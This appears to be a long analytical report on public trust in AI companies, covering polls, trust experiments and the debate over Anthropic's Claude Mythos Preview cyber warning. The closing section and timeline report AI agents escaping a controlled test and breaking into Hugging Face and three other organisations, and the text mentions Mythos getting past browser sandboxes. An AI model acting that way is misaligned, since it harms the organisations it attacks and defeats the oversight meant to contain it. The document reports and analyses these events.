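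A test that every side accepts may miss the main point of the dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one test from a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that researchers may have to settle for testing a side issue on which all the theories make predictions. A theory may then need extra assumptions to make a prediction about that issue, and its supporters can blame those assumptions if the prediction fails.

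The method should work best on narrow questions with quick answers. Northgate's admirer and critic could choose an evaluator, agree on 100 tasks and write down what they would conclude from one leak, nine or thirty. Neither could decide afterwards that the test had been too small or that the result was what they had expected. They might still disagree about what a leak rate implies for the danger of much more capable models, which is closer to the disagreement that remained after two months of debate.

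## Surveys and experiments about trust in AI companies

Northgate's admirer and critic both have firm opinions of the lab before they agree on a test. Polls suggest that most Americans distrust the AI industry as a whole but are less sure what they think of particular labs. There are many more polls measuring these attitudes than experiments testing how they affect people's reading of safety evidence.

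### Distrust of the industry

In September 2026, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3 per cent had a lot, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

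People also suspect the companies' motives. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) describes a May 2026 YouGov poll that asked Americans why AI companies encourage people to use the technology. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make tasks easier, so some people must have chosen both kinds of motive. They could interpret a lab's warning as either a public service or a bid for influence.

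This distrust makes people less inclined to believe a lab's own statements. The communications firm Edelman found that people trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI, according to Fortune (2025). But a friend who uses a chatbot every day can't test whether it would help someone build a weapon, so the people others trust more may know little about the most serious dangers.

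Some polls that seem to be about AI developers cover businesses in general. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. Respondents could have been thinking of their bank or employer rather than an AI developer such as OpenAI.

Opinions of particular labs are harder to measure. In May 2026, the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with only 10 per cent, and 59 per cent chose none of the companies or were unsure, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). For online search, 54 per cent named Google as the company they trusted. A voter might answer "none" because they have compared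 all eight companies and distrust them, or because they can't tell them apart. New evidence would have to overcome a strong prior attitude in the first case but hardly any in the second. Veleonis advises businesses on public opinion, so it benefits when companies worry about results like these.

### Why Anthropic did well in one poll and badly in another

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States each year. In the 2026 edition, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios. In the co/efficient poll, more voters viewed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI unfavourably than favourably, by margins of between 20 and 42 percentage points. The two polls differed in several ways, which Axios (2026) and Veleonis describe in their notes on methods.

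| | Axios Harris | co/efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Adults, who rated only companies they were very or somewhat familiar with | Registered voters |
| When | 13 February to 3 March 2026 | 2 to 4 May 2026 |
| How | Online | Mobile text and landline |
| Sample | About 325 people per company | 1,566 people |
| Result for Anthropic | 15th out of 100 | Negative by at least 20 points |

The restriction to people familiar with a company could account for much of the conflict. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters are familiar with Northgate, and that 60 per cent of them view it favourably and 25 per cent unfavourably. The other 70 per cent know only that it makes AI, and 10 per cent of them view it favourably and 55 per cent unfavourably. Among all voters, 25 per cent would then view it favourably and 46 per cent unfavourably. Northgate would be popular in a poll like Harris's and have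 a net rating of minus 21 points in a poll like co/efficient's, even if nobody changed their mind between the two.

British data suggest that people who have little to do with AI judge its makers harshly. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports a YouGov survey in which 59 per cent of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52 per cent for arms manufacturers. Among people who never used AI, the figure for AI companies was 76 per cent. Daily users were the only group in which more people had a favourable opinion (41 per cent) than an unfavourable one (34 per cent). TechRadar suggested that exposure to AI changes people's opinion of the companies, but people who already dislike the companies may also avoid their products.

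Familiarity doesn't always make people less worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 44 per cent of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were excited about it, compared with 12 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to be very concerned (50 per cent, compared with 31 per cent). Familiarity alone also can't explain why Anthropic ranked so far above OpenAI, since Harris restricted the ratings of both companies in the same way.

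The two polls also measured different things. Harris combined ratings on seven aspects of reputation, and its model covers business prospects and relevance to society as well as trust and character. A person could rate Anthropic highly as a successful and important company without trusting it to handle a dangerous AI model. Its ranking also shows only how a company compares with the other 99, not how many people like it.

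Opinions of the companies' leaders depend just as much on how pollsters ask about them. In the co/efficient poll, unfavourable opinions of Dario Amodei outnumbered favourable ones by 33 points, compared with 51 points for Sam Altman. But Amodei did worse than Altman in a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. About 76 per cent did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI, compared with around 70 per cent for Altman, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*.

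Young people may see the two men differently. However, 35 per cent of respondents trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the most trusted leader in that survey, and 65 per cent distrusted him. These figures add up to 100, so respondents apparently couldn't answer that they didn't know. Someone who has never heard of Amodei could reasonably answer that they don't trust him, and the survey would count them among his critics even though they have no prior attitude to him.

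### OpenAI and the parties

In 2024, Republicans gave OpenAI a reputation score 1 point higher than Democrats did. By 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, according to Axios. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X, but Anthropic's was only 1 point.

Harris had about 325 ratings per company, so perhaps 110 came from supporters of each party. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, the gap between two groups of that size would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Anthropic's true gap could therefore be several points in either direction. The 11-point growth in OpenAI's gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Harris changed its scoring model in 2026 but says the change moved companies' overall scores by an average of only 0.1 points.

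OpenAI's gap could have grown for several reasons. Donald Trump became president between the two surveys, and his support for AI may have reassured Republicans, as party cues do in experiments. Axios also notes that younger voters lean left and worry about entry-level jobs, so part of the apparent party difference may be an age difference. The people familiar with OpenAI in 2026 may also have differed from those familiar with it in 2024.

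The small gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of Anthropic is surprising, given the company's dispute with the Trump administration. If people simply sided with their party, Democrats should have rated Anthropic higher than Republicans did. The dispute may have cancelled out, for Anthropic, the Republican lean that other AI companies acquired, or many people may have rated Anthropic before they heard about the dispute, since the ratings ended on 3 March.

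Democrats are more likely than Republicans to worry about AI's risks and pace, but the two parties trust its information about equally. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In March, 20 per cent of Democrats and 19 per cent of Republicans trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time.

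Two YouGov surveys from the same week in September seem to contradict each other. The 24-point gap on serious risks comes from one of them. In the other, which covered a wide range of questions, opinions did not closely follow party or age, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Because the same firm ran both surveys at nearly the same time, the wording of the questions is a more likely explanation than a change in opinion. Democrats and Republicans may agree that companies need watching but differ over how strongly to describe the danger.

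Party cues may also be weaker on AI than on older political issues, because people have less reason to follow their party's lead on a subject if they don't trust the party to handle it. The Los Angeles Times reported that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and that roughly three in ten of each trusted neither party.

If the partisan gap in opinions of OpenAI persists, Republicans and Democrats will on average have different expectations of its next system card. Party is still a poor predictor of any one reader's view, because many Democrats like OpenAI and many Republicans don't. In Britain, opinions of AI companies differ much less by party than by how often people use AI.

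### Opinion before and after the disclosures of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and leading labs called for a slowdown. If such news changes public opinion, polls that repeat the same question should show it.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
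|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| Unfavourable view of AI (Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026)) | 51% (September) | 45% (October) |

These results do not show a clear move in either direction. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. In the Navigator Research polls, opinion moved the other way. Favourable opinions rose from 42 to 46 per cent and unfavourable ones fell by 6 points, while alarming news was still coming out. If each Navigator poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin on a change would be about 4.4 points,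 so the 6-point fall may be real, but it could also come from differences between the two samples.

Quinnipiac's polls give the best comparison because the first one came well before the summer. The August Reuters/Ipsos poll is a weaker baseline, since the first disclosures came in July and may already have affected its results. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change is between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The summer's news could have made the public slightly more pessimistic about AI, but a large shift is unlikely.

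Opinion had already worsened before any of these disclosures. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by the summer of 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Anyone who compared only 2025 with late 2026 might blame the summer's incidents for a change that had happened earlier.

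Most of the public probably noticed the news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the labs' calls for a slowdown and more oversight. But if each of those people had changed their opinion by 5 points, Coppock's typical effect for a single article or video, the national figure would have moved by about 3.5 points at first and by less than 2 points after ten days, as the effect faded. Pollsters would need about 8,500 people in each survey to measure a change with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Weeks of news coverage could have more effect than one article, but smaller polls could still miss an effect of several points.

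People who already expected AI companies to lose control of their models also had less to learn from the incidents. Other readers may have changed their opinions in opposite directions. For instance, some may have thought worse of OpenAI's safeguards while others gave the company credit for admitting what happened. These changes could cancel out in a national average.

The questions are also too general to show whether the news changed trust in a particular company or model. Each asks about AI as a whole, so the answers may reflect views on medical scans and job losses as well as agents that break into computers. A person might stop trusting OpenAI's agents but still expect AI to do more good than harm. To measure that loss of trust, a pollster would have to ask the same people about the same company or model before and after the news. Even then, other events in the same months could have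 caused the change.

### What experiments have tested

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people learn. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reported the US experiment in which people trusted news of advances in AI less than news of other advances. In March and April 2024, 1,491 participants each read three short texts. One group read about the language abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and chatbots that act as romantic partners. The other group read about how babies learn language, a possible treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love.

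Trust in the AI advance was 0.75 standard deviations lower for language, 0.23 lower for medicine and 1.22 lower for relationships. Participants also reported how afraid and excited they felt, how well they understood each advance and whether it could benefit humanity. Differences in these answers accounted for about 90 per cent of the trust gap in medicine but less than half of it in language. But participants gave these answers and their trust ratings at the same time, so distrust may have caused some of the fear rather than the other way round.

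The texts in each pair also differed in ways other than whether they involved AI. The chatbot text described a product that people might find disturbing, while the text about love described a scientific finding. Distrust of artificial romance, rather than of AI in general, may therefore explain part of the largest gap.

The researchers asked participants how much they already knew about developments in AI or, in the other group, in science, and found that this made no difference to the effect. They did not measure participants' prior attitude to AI or to any company, and people who know about AI don't necessarily like it, as the Quinnipiac figures on knowledgeable people show. The result therefore does not establish whether admirers and critics of OpenAI would have responded differently to the text about its models.

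Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, studied trust in companies rather than technologies. They asked 600 people in Singapore to rate how much they trusted unnamed AI companies, each described in five short statements. The statements covered how fully the company explained its technology, whether it considered the benefits to society and listened to customers, whose standards it followed, what data it used, and how well its technology coped with complex situations. Each statement had three versions, giving 243 possible companies. Every participant rated 40 of them, and the researchers treated the first 13 ratings as practice.

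| Best version of each statement, compared with the worst | Increase in trust rating |
|---|---|
| Full explanations of the technology, not none | 1.8 points |
| Considers benefits to society and listens to customers, not neither | 1.5 points |
| Follows international standards, not only its own | 0.6 points |
| Technology copes with many complex situations, not only standard ones | 0.1 points |

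A company with the worst version of every quality had an estimated rating of 2.9. Full explanations and attention to society and customers would together raise that to about 6.2. Having both qualities raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. Prissé and colleagues took this to mean that people trust what a company says when its actions support it.

The experiment doesn't show that publishing a longer system card would win over an AI lab's critics. The experimenters told participants as a fact that a company gave full explanations, but in real life the company makes that claim itself, and a critic may not believe it. None of the statements reported a safety test or an accident. The weak effect of performance also doesn't show that people would ignore a dangerous fault, because even the worst version described technology that did its standard job.

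The researchers measured participants' trust in ten AI technologies, but only after participants had rated the companies. Participants who trusted the technologies more gave companies higher ratings, and adjusting for this barely changed the estimated effects. But the adjustment doesn't show whether trusting and distrustful people valued explanations equally. Rating 40 imaginary companies could also have changed participants' trust in AI before the researchers measured it. It would be better to ask participants how much they trust real companies before they rate the imaginary ones.

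In a 2023 study of real companies cited by Prissé and colleagues, Frank and Otterbring found that people who trusted a company more were more willing to adopt its AI services. This connects prior attitudes with what people intend to use, but doesn't show how they would judge a bad test result.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment comes closer to the question because they gave some people a reason to distrust ChatGPT before those people argued with it. However, the distrust was new, and the arguments were about economics. None of these experiments varied both the lab's name and the safety finding, so none can show whether the same finding changes people's beliefs more when it concerns a lab they dislike.

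### An experiment that would combine the two

Such an experiment would first measure prior attitudes to particular labs, because general questions would not be enough. For example, YouGov asked on 13 November 2026, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026)). Someone who admires Amodei and dislikes Altman would have to average those opinions to answer.

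The survey *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked how much people trusted AI companies, whether they thought the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought the creators of an AI could control all its versions. Researchers could adapt these questions for a new experiment. A person might answer differently about each company, so researchers should repeat the questions for each one and include a "no opinion" option. They should ask the questions a few weeks before the experiment, so that participants don't feel they have to defend an answer they have just given.

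Participants would then estimate, for example, in how many of 100 office tasks a lab's newest model leaks private data. The researchers would randomly choose which lab each person read about, whether the test result they saw was better or worse than most people expected, and whether it came from the lab or an independent evaluator. A control group would read something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone would estimate the leak rate again, rate the quality of the test, and say how much they trusted the lab and what rules they wanted for it. These questions have to be separate because people may call a test poor and still change their estimate, as happened in the death penalty experiments.

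The researchers could also show the lab's name to half the participants before the result and to the other half after it, as in Little and Nunnari's experiments.

| What the researchers might find | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Admirers and critics change their estimates by similar amounts, whoever ran the test | Prior attitude affects where people start but not how they respond |
| They respond differently only when the lab reports its own result | They disagree about whether the lab is honest |
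| They respond differently even to an independent test, and more so when they see the lab's name first | The name affects how they read the result, through either expectations or wishes |

The last two patterns could occur together. The third pattern would not prove motivated reasoning, since schemas can have the same effect. To tell the two apart, researchers could pay some participants for accurate estimates, which should reduce the effect of wishes more than the effect of honest expectations.

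Choosing which findings to show participants would be difficult. Researchers can't fairly tell people that a real company's model leaks data if it doesn't. They could use real results, since the same developer often does well on one test and badly on another, as Google did in Gray Swan's tracker. But the good and bad results would then concern different faults, and people might care more about one of them. Researchers could instead invent good and bad results for the same fault and tell participants that the cases are hypothetical. This would allow an exact comparison, but people may react less strongly to a fault they know is imaginary.

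The experiment would also have to be large. With one lab and one source, researchers would need about 3,100 people with an opinion of the lab to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between how admirers and critics respond on a 100-point scale. This assumes that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Two labs and two sources would take about 12,500 people, although adjusting for each person's first estimate could roughly halve that number. The researchers would have to contact many more people than they need, because much of the public may have no clear opinion of any AI lab.

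## The reception of Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

### The precedent of GPT-2

Many people who doubted Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had heard a similar one from OpenAI in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a small version first and then larger ones, a method it called staged release, and made the full model public in November.

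Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, that nothing happened after GPT-2's release, except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that some of the people who wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement later moved to Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Marcus summed up their routine as "scare, hype, release". Critics like these now use GPT-2 as shorthand for a warning that also serves as an advertisement.

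The overlap in authors between the GPT-2 and Mythos warnings is a fair reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement about danger, but GPT-2 is weaker evidence about Mythos itself. OpenAI was predicting how strangers would use a new tool, which nobody could test in advance, while Anthropic said its model had already found specific flaws in specific programs. The lack of apparent harm from GPT-2 in 2019 is also ambiguous, because OpenAI staged the release to prevent harm. However, the delay probably prevented little, since GPT-2 was much weaker than later public models.

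### What Anthropic claimed and what it withheld

On 7 April, Anthropic warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long and did not plan to make the model generally available.

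On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described a few flaws that programmers had already fixed. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. They also compared Mythos with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

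More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For some flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of a report. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has altered the text. A matching hash would prove that the company had written the report by April, but not that the flaw in it was important.

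The claim of thousands of serious flaws also relied on extrapolation. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Tom's Hardware objected that 198 reviews was very few for such a claim. A random sample of that size would be adequate, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws it considered most severe, so the same rate may not hold for the rest.

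Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also gave up sales to everyone else while competing with OpenAI and Google.

But credits for a company's own product probably cost it less than their face value, and participants could pay to keep using the model once the credits ran out. Olson noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for powerful but responsibly managed models could help the sale. Outsiders could not work out how much the restriction cost the company, so they could not tell how strong a signal it was.

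### Objections to the evidence and to the motive

Some people thought Mythos was a real advance. Willison, an independent software developer, thought it sounded like "an industry-wide reckoning in the making" and might justify a huge investment in security. The security company Palo Alto Networks called the model a "game changer", according to Fortune (2026), but the company was a launch partner. Willison was not a partner, so he had less reason to flatter Anthropic, but he also had no access to the model.

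Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the evidence was incomplete. In comments published by the institute, she said that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or reported how often it raised false alarms. She also objected to Anthropic's motive, arguing that keeping the model private supported the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from checking its claims. Khlaaf is a former OpenAI safety engineer and a longstanding critic of Anthropic. When Anthropic weakened a core safety commitment, she said it had always fallen short in preventing harm to people, according to the AI Now Institute.

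Khlaaf's objections to the evidence are worth considering whatever she thinks of Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues reported no false alarms in their search of one video program, where automated tools had run the flawed line five million times without catching the problem. However, they had concentrated on a type of flaw that software can easily confirm, and they gave no overall false-alarm rate. Tom's Hardware also cited an analysis by the software company Red Hat, which found that many of the bugs were not security problems. The AI adviser Henry Ajder disagreed with Khlaaf and said the claims appeared substantial.

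In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus made three objections to Anthropic's evidence. Sandboxing, which keeps a compromised program away from the rest of the computer, was switched off for the test. In a simplified test, models that anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. And Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He also felt that "we were played", which is an objection to Anthropic's motive. Marcus has long argued that people overrate language models, so a real breakthrough would be awkward for him.

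His point about sandboxing limits what the Firefox comparison can show, although Carlini and colleagues described a case in which Mythos got past a browser's sandboxes. Another of Anthropic's own results supports his caution. In one exploit test, Mythos fully succeeded 72 per cent of the time, but nearly always using the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos's success rate fell to 4.4 per cent.

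The comparison with smaller models is less convincing. The security company AISLE gave eight of them a section of code with a flaw that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight found it. AISLE acknowledged that it often gave the models hints, whereas a real search starts with an entire program and no hints. The computer scientist Cal Newport cited this experiment in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. He also cited a post by the head of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently without realising that it described the same experiment. A reader pointed this out in the comments. Newport had counted the same evidence twice, which is easy to do when one agrees with it.

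Newport also noted that Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known security benchmark, up from 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, and called this "solid incremental progress". But the same scores mean Mythos failed about half as often as Opus 4.6, which sounds more impressive.

How large the advance appears also depends on which models Mythos is compared with. In the system card, Anthropic described a "striking leap" over its previous model. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the technologist Ramez Naam found that Mythos broke the trend of Anthropic's earlier models but did not represent an acceleration across the industry. Claude models had usually been well behind OpenAI's, and Mythos moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether this analysis was meaningful.

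Sam Altman questioned Anthropic's motive, calling its messaging "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. As head of OpenAI, he had an interest in playing down a rival's model, and he had himself said in 2023 that AI posed an existential risk. A company can use fear to advertise a real danger, so even if Altman was right about the marketing, readers would still need evidence about what Mythos could do.

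David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, was less dismissive of the warning than some reports suggested. Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’*, listed him among the critics who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or influencing regulation for its own benefit. Sacks had made that accusation in October 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He had also blamed the company for state regulations that he thought were damaging start-ups, in which investors like him have a stake.

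On his podcast in April, Sacks said that people should always ask whether Anthropic's warnings were a tactic, but that this one was "more on the real side", according to Fortune (2026). He reasoned that models that write code better should also be better at finding bugs. This reasoning did not depend on Anthropic's word, so he could accept the claim while still distrusting the company.

### The UK institute's tests

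The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, ran its own tests of Mythos. It needed Anthropic's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but it does not profit from the company's sales. It published the first results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

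With only ten attempts, a difference as large as three completed attempts to none would occur by chance about one time in five even if Mythos and Opus were equally capable. The average number of steps and the capture-the-flag results are therefore important additional evidence that Mythos was better.

AISI also explained why real attacks would be harder. Its simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial part.

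These results support the claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but they do not test Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws in real software. Khlaaf's question about false alarms therefore remains unanswered. AISI called the model "a step up" but added that cyber performance was already improving rapidly, which partly supports Marcus.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete the company simulation. AISI judged the two models to be at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

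In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing roughly threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or roughly sixfold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded both trends, but it was unclear whether this was the start of a new, faster trend. Mythos's result counts against Marcus's view that it was only an incremental improvement, at least on these tasks. GPT-5.5's result shows that Anthropic was not the only company making such rapid progress.

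### What happened afterwards, and who changed position

Later events gave both admirers and critics of Anthropic something to cite.

| Event | How it could support the warning | How it could undermine the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos within about a month | The capability was real and spread quickly, as Anthropic had predicted | Mythos was not exceptional |
| Anthropic put a version of Mythos on general sale in June | The company had developed better safeguards | The model was never too dangerous to sell |
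| No disaster had occurred by June | Defenders had used their head start | Anthropic had exaggerated the danger |
| The US government restricted Mythos 5 | Officials considered it dangerous | Officials were already in a dispute with Anthropic |

Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use the OpenAI model. If so, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a head start of only weeks. But OpenAI was cautious too. It offered a version with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). This was a limited form of the restricted access that had brought Anthropic so much attention.

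Marcus was even more critical in June than in April. He wrote that the world had not ended and that Anthropic had simply added some guardrails and released the model. His April article had mostly challenged the evidence, but the June one focused on motive and did not discuss AISI's results.

Neither of Marcus's new points is strong evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. The company had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer similar models widely, once it had better safeguards. A lab that meant its warning might therefore have released such a model, as might one that exaggerated for publicity, though a release after only two months fits Marcus's account somewhat better. The absence of a disaster fits both accounts, because once a flaw is fixed, no one can see how much damage it would have done.

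Some critics rejected the evidence more completely. In June, flyingpenguin's *The National Academies Launders Mythos* criticised a report from the US National Academies for repeating Mythos's 83.1 per cent benchmark score. It correctly noted that Anthropic itself had reported the score. But it also claimed that others had proved the score false, citing AISLE's experiment, which tested different models on a different task.

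In September, Khlaaf still said that people must be able to "prove or disprove" scientific claims, according to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. By then, the debate was about whether AI could kill everyone. Anthropic also kept its position. On 22 May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, again called Mythos a "step-change" over earlier models. Of the prominent critics, Sacks came closest to changing position, within ten days of the announcement.

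According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the US government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5, a later model, to about 100 companies and federal agencies that summer, two weeks after forcing a suspension. The government's dispute with Anthropic is unlikely to fully explain these restrictions, because officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 approved organisations. But officials were not entirely independent judges of the original warning, since Anthropic had briefed some of them about Mythos in April.

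On 6 October, six months after the warning, Anthropic announced three levels of access for security professionals who wanted to use its models' advanced cyber capabilities with fewer restrictions. The company was therefore still treating these capabilities as dangerous. A critic could reply that restricted access had become part of what it sells.

None of this shows how much people's prior attitudes to Anthropic affected their judgement. Nobody measured what these commentators believed about Mythos before and after the AISI results, and people who have taken a public position have more reason to defend it than ordinary readers do. There is also no case of another lab giving the same warning with the same evidence. GPT-5.5 was similarly capable, but it came out after Mythos and OpenAI released it differently, so a difference in reception might not reflect people's opinions of the two companies.

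### Why so many people dismissed the warning

People who work on AI safety debated why otherwise reasonable people had dismissed the warning as hype. Some defended the sceptics, arguing that companies rarely turn down revenue, so one that appears to either is unusually ethical or has a commercial reason. They said someone who knows little about Anthropic would need more evidence to believe it was unusually ethical than to believe it had a commercial reason.

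The way Anthropic made the announcement also encouraged suspicion. It created a polished website that looked like a product launch, when it could have arranged the partnerships quietly and let AISI publish its results first. Anthropic's defenders replied that the company could have attracted even more attention by letting hackers demonstrate what the model could do.

Another participant agreed that "it is marketing" was a reasonable default, but only for someone who knew nothing about AI, cybersecurity or Anthropic and ignored the technical information. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives was no reason to ignore AISI's tests. The warning could be both marketing and true, and Tom's Hardware called it "part-marketing, part-truth".

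Khlaaf asked for specific missing figures, which does not fit the more pessimistic view that most people understand AI so poorly that their reactions have almost nothing to do with the evidence. If that view were right, better communication would make little difference. It may be true of people who only saw the headlines.

Some people tried to persuade sceptics by pointing out that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had grown from $9 billion in December to $30 billion in April. The company could not keep up with demand, so it seemed to have little need for a publicity stunt. But a company that cannot meet demand gives up little by withholding a model, so the same facts also make the restriction a weaker sign of sincerity.

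The main cybersecurity assessment took up about six of the system card's more than 200 pages, and it compared Mythos only with Anthropic's other models. Even people who believed the warning thought Anthropic should have supported it better. They suggested testing rival models in the same way, being more open about the company's conflict of interest and giving priority to independent evaluators. Sceptics had respected AISI's analysis more than Anthropic's own, though some people suspect evaluators of being too close to the labs.

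They also worried that the public would lose patience. If people see each warning as self-serving, they may ignore a later, more urgent one. But if Anthropic had stayed silent and news of the model had leaked, rumours could have spread out of control and critics could have accused the company of planning the leak.

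## The reception of the 2026 agent break-ins and the calls to slow down

A few months after Anthropic warned about what Mythos could do, the public learned that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used AI platform. Other labs then disclosed incidents of their own. Most commentators accepted that the break-ins had happened but disagreed about what they meant and who gained from the alarm.

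| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an internal test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on the Hugging Face break-in |
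| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
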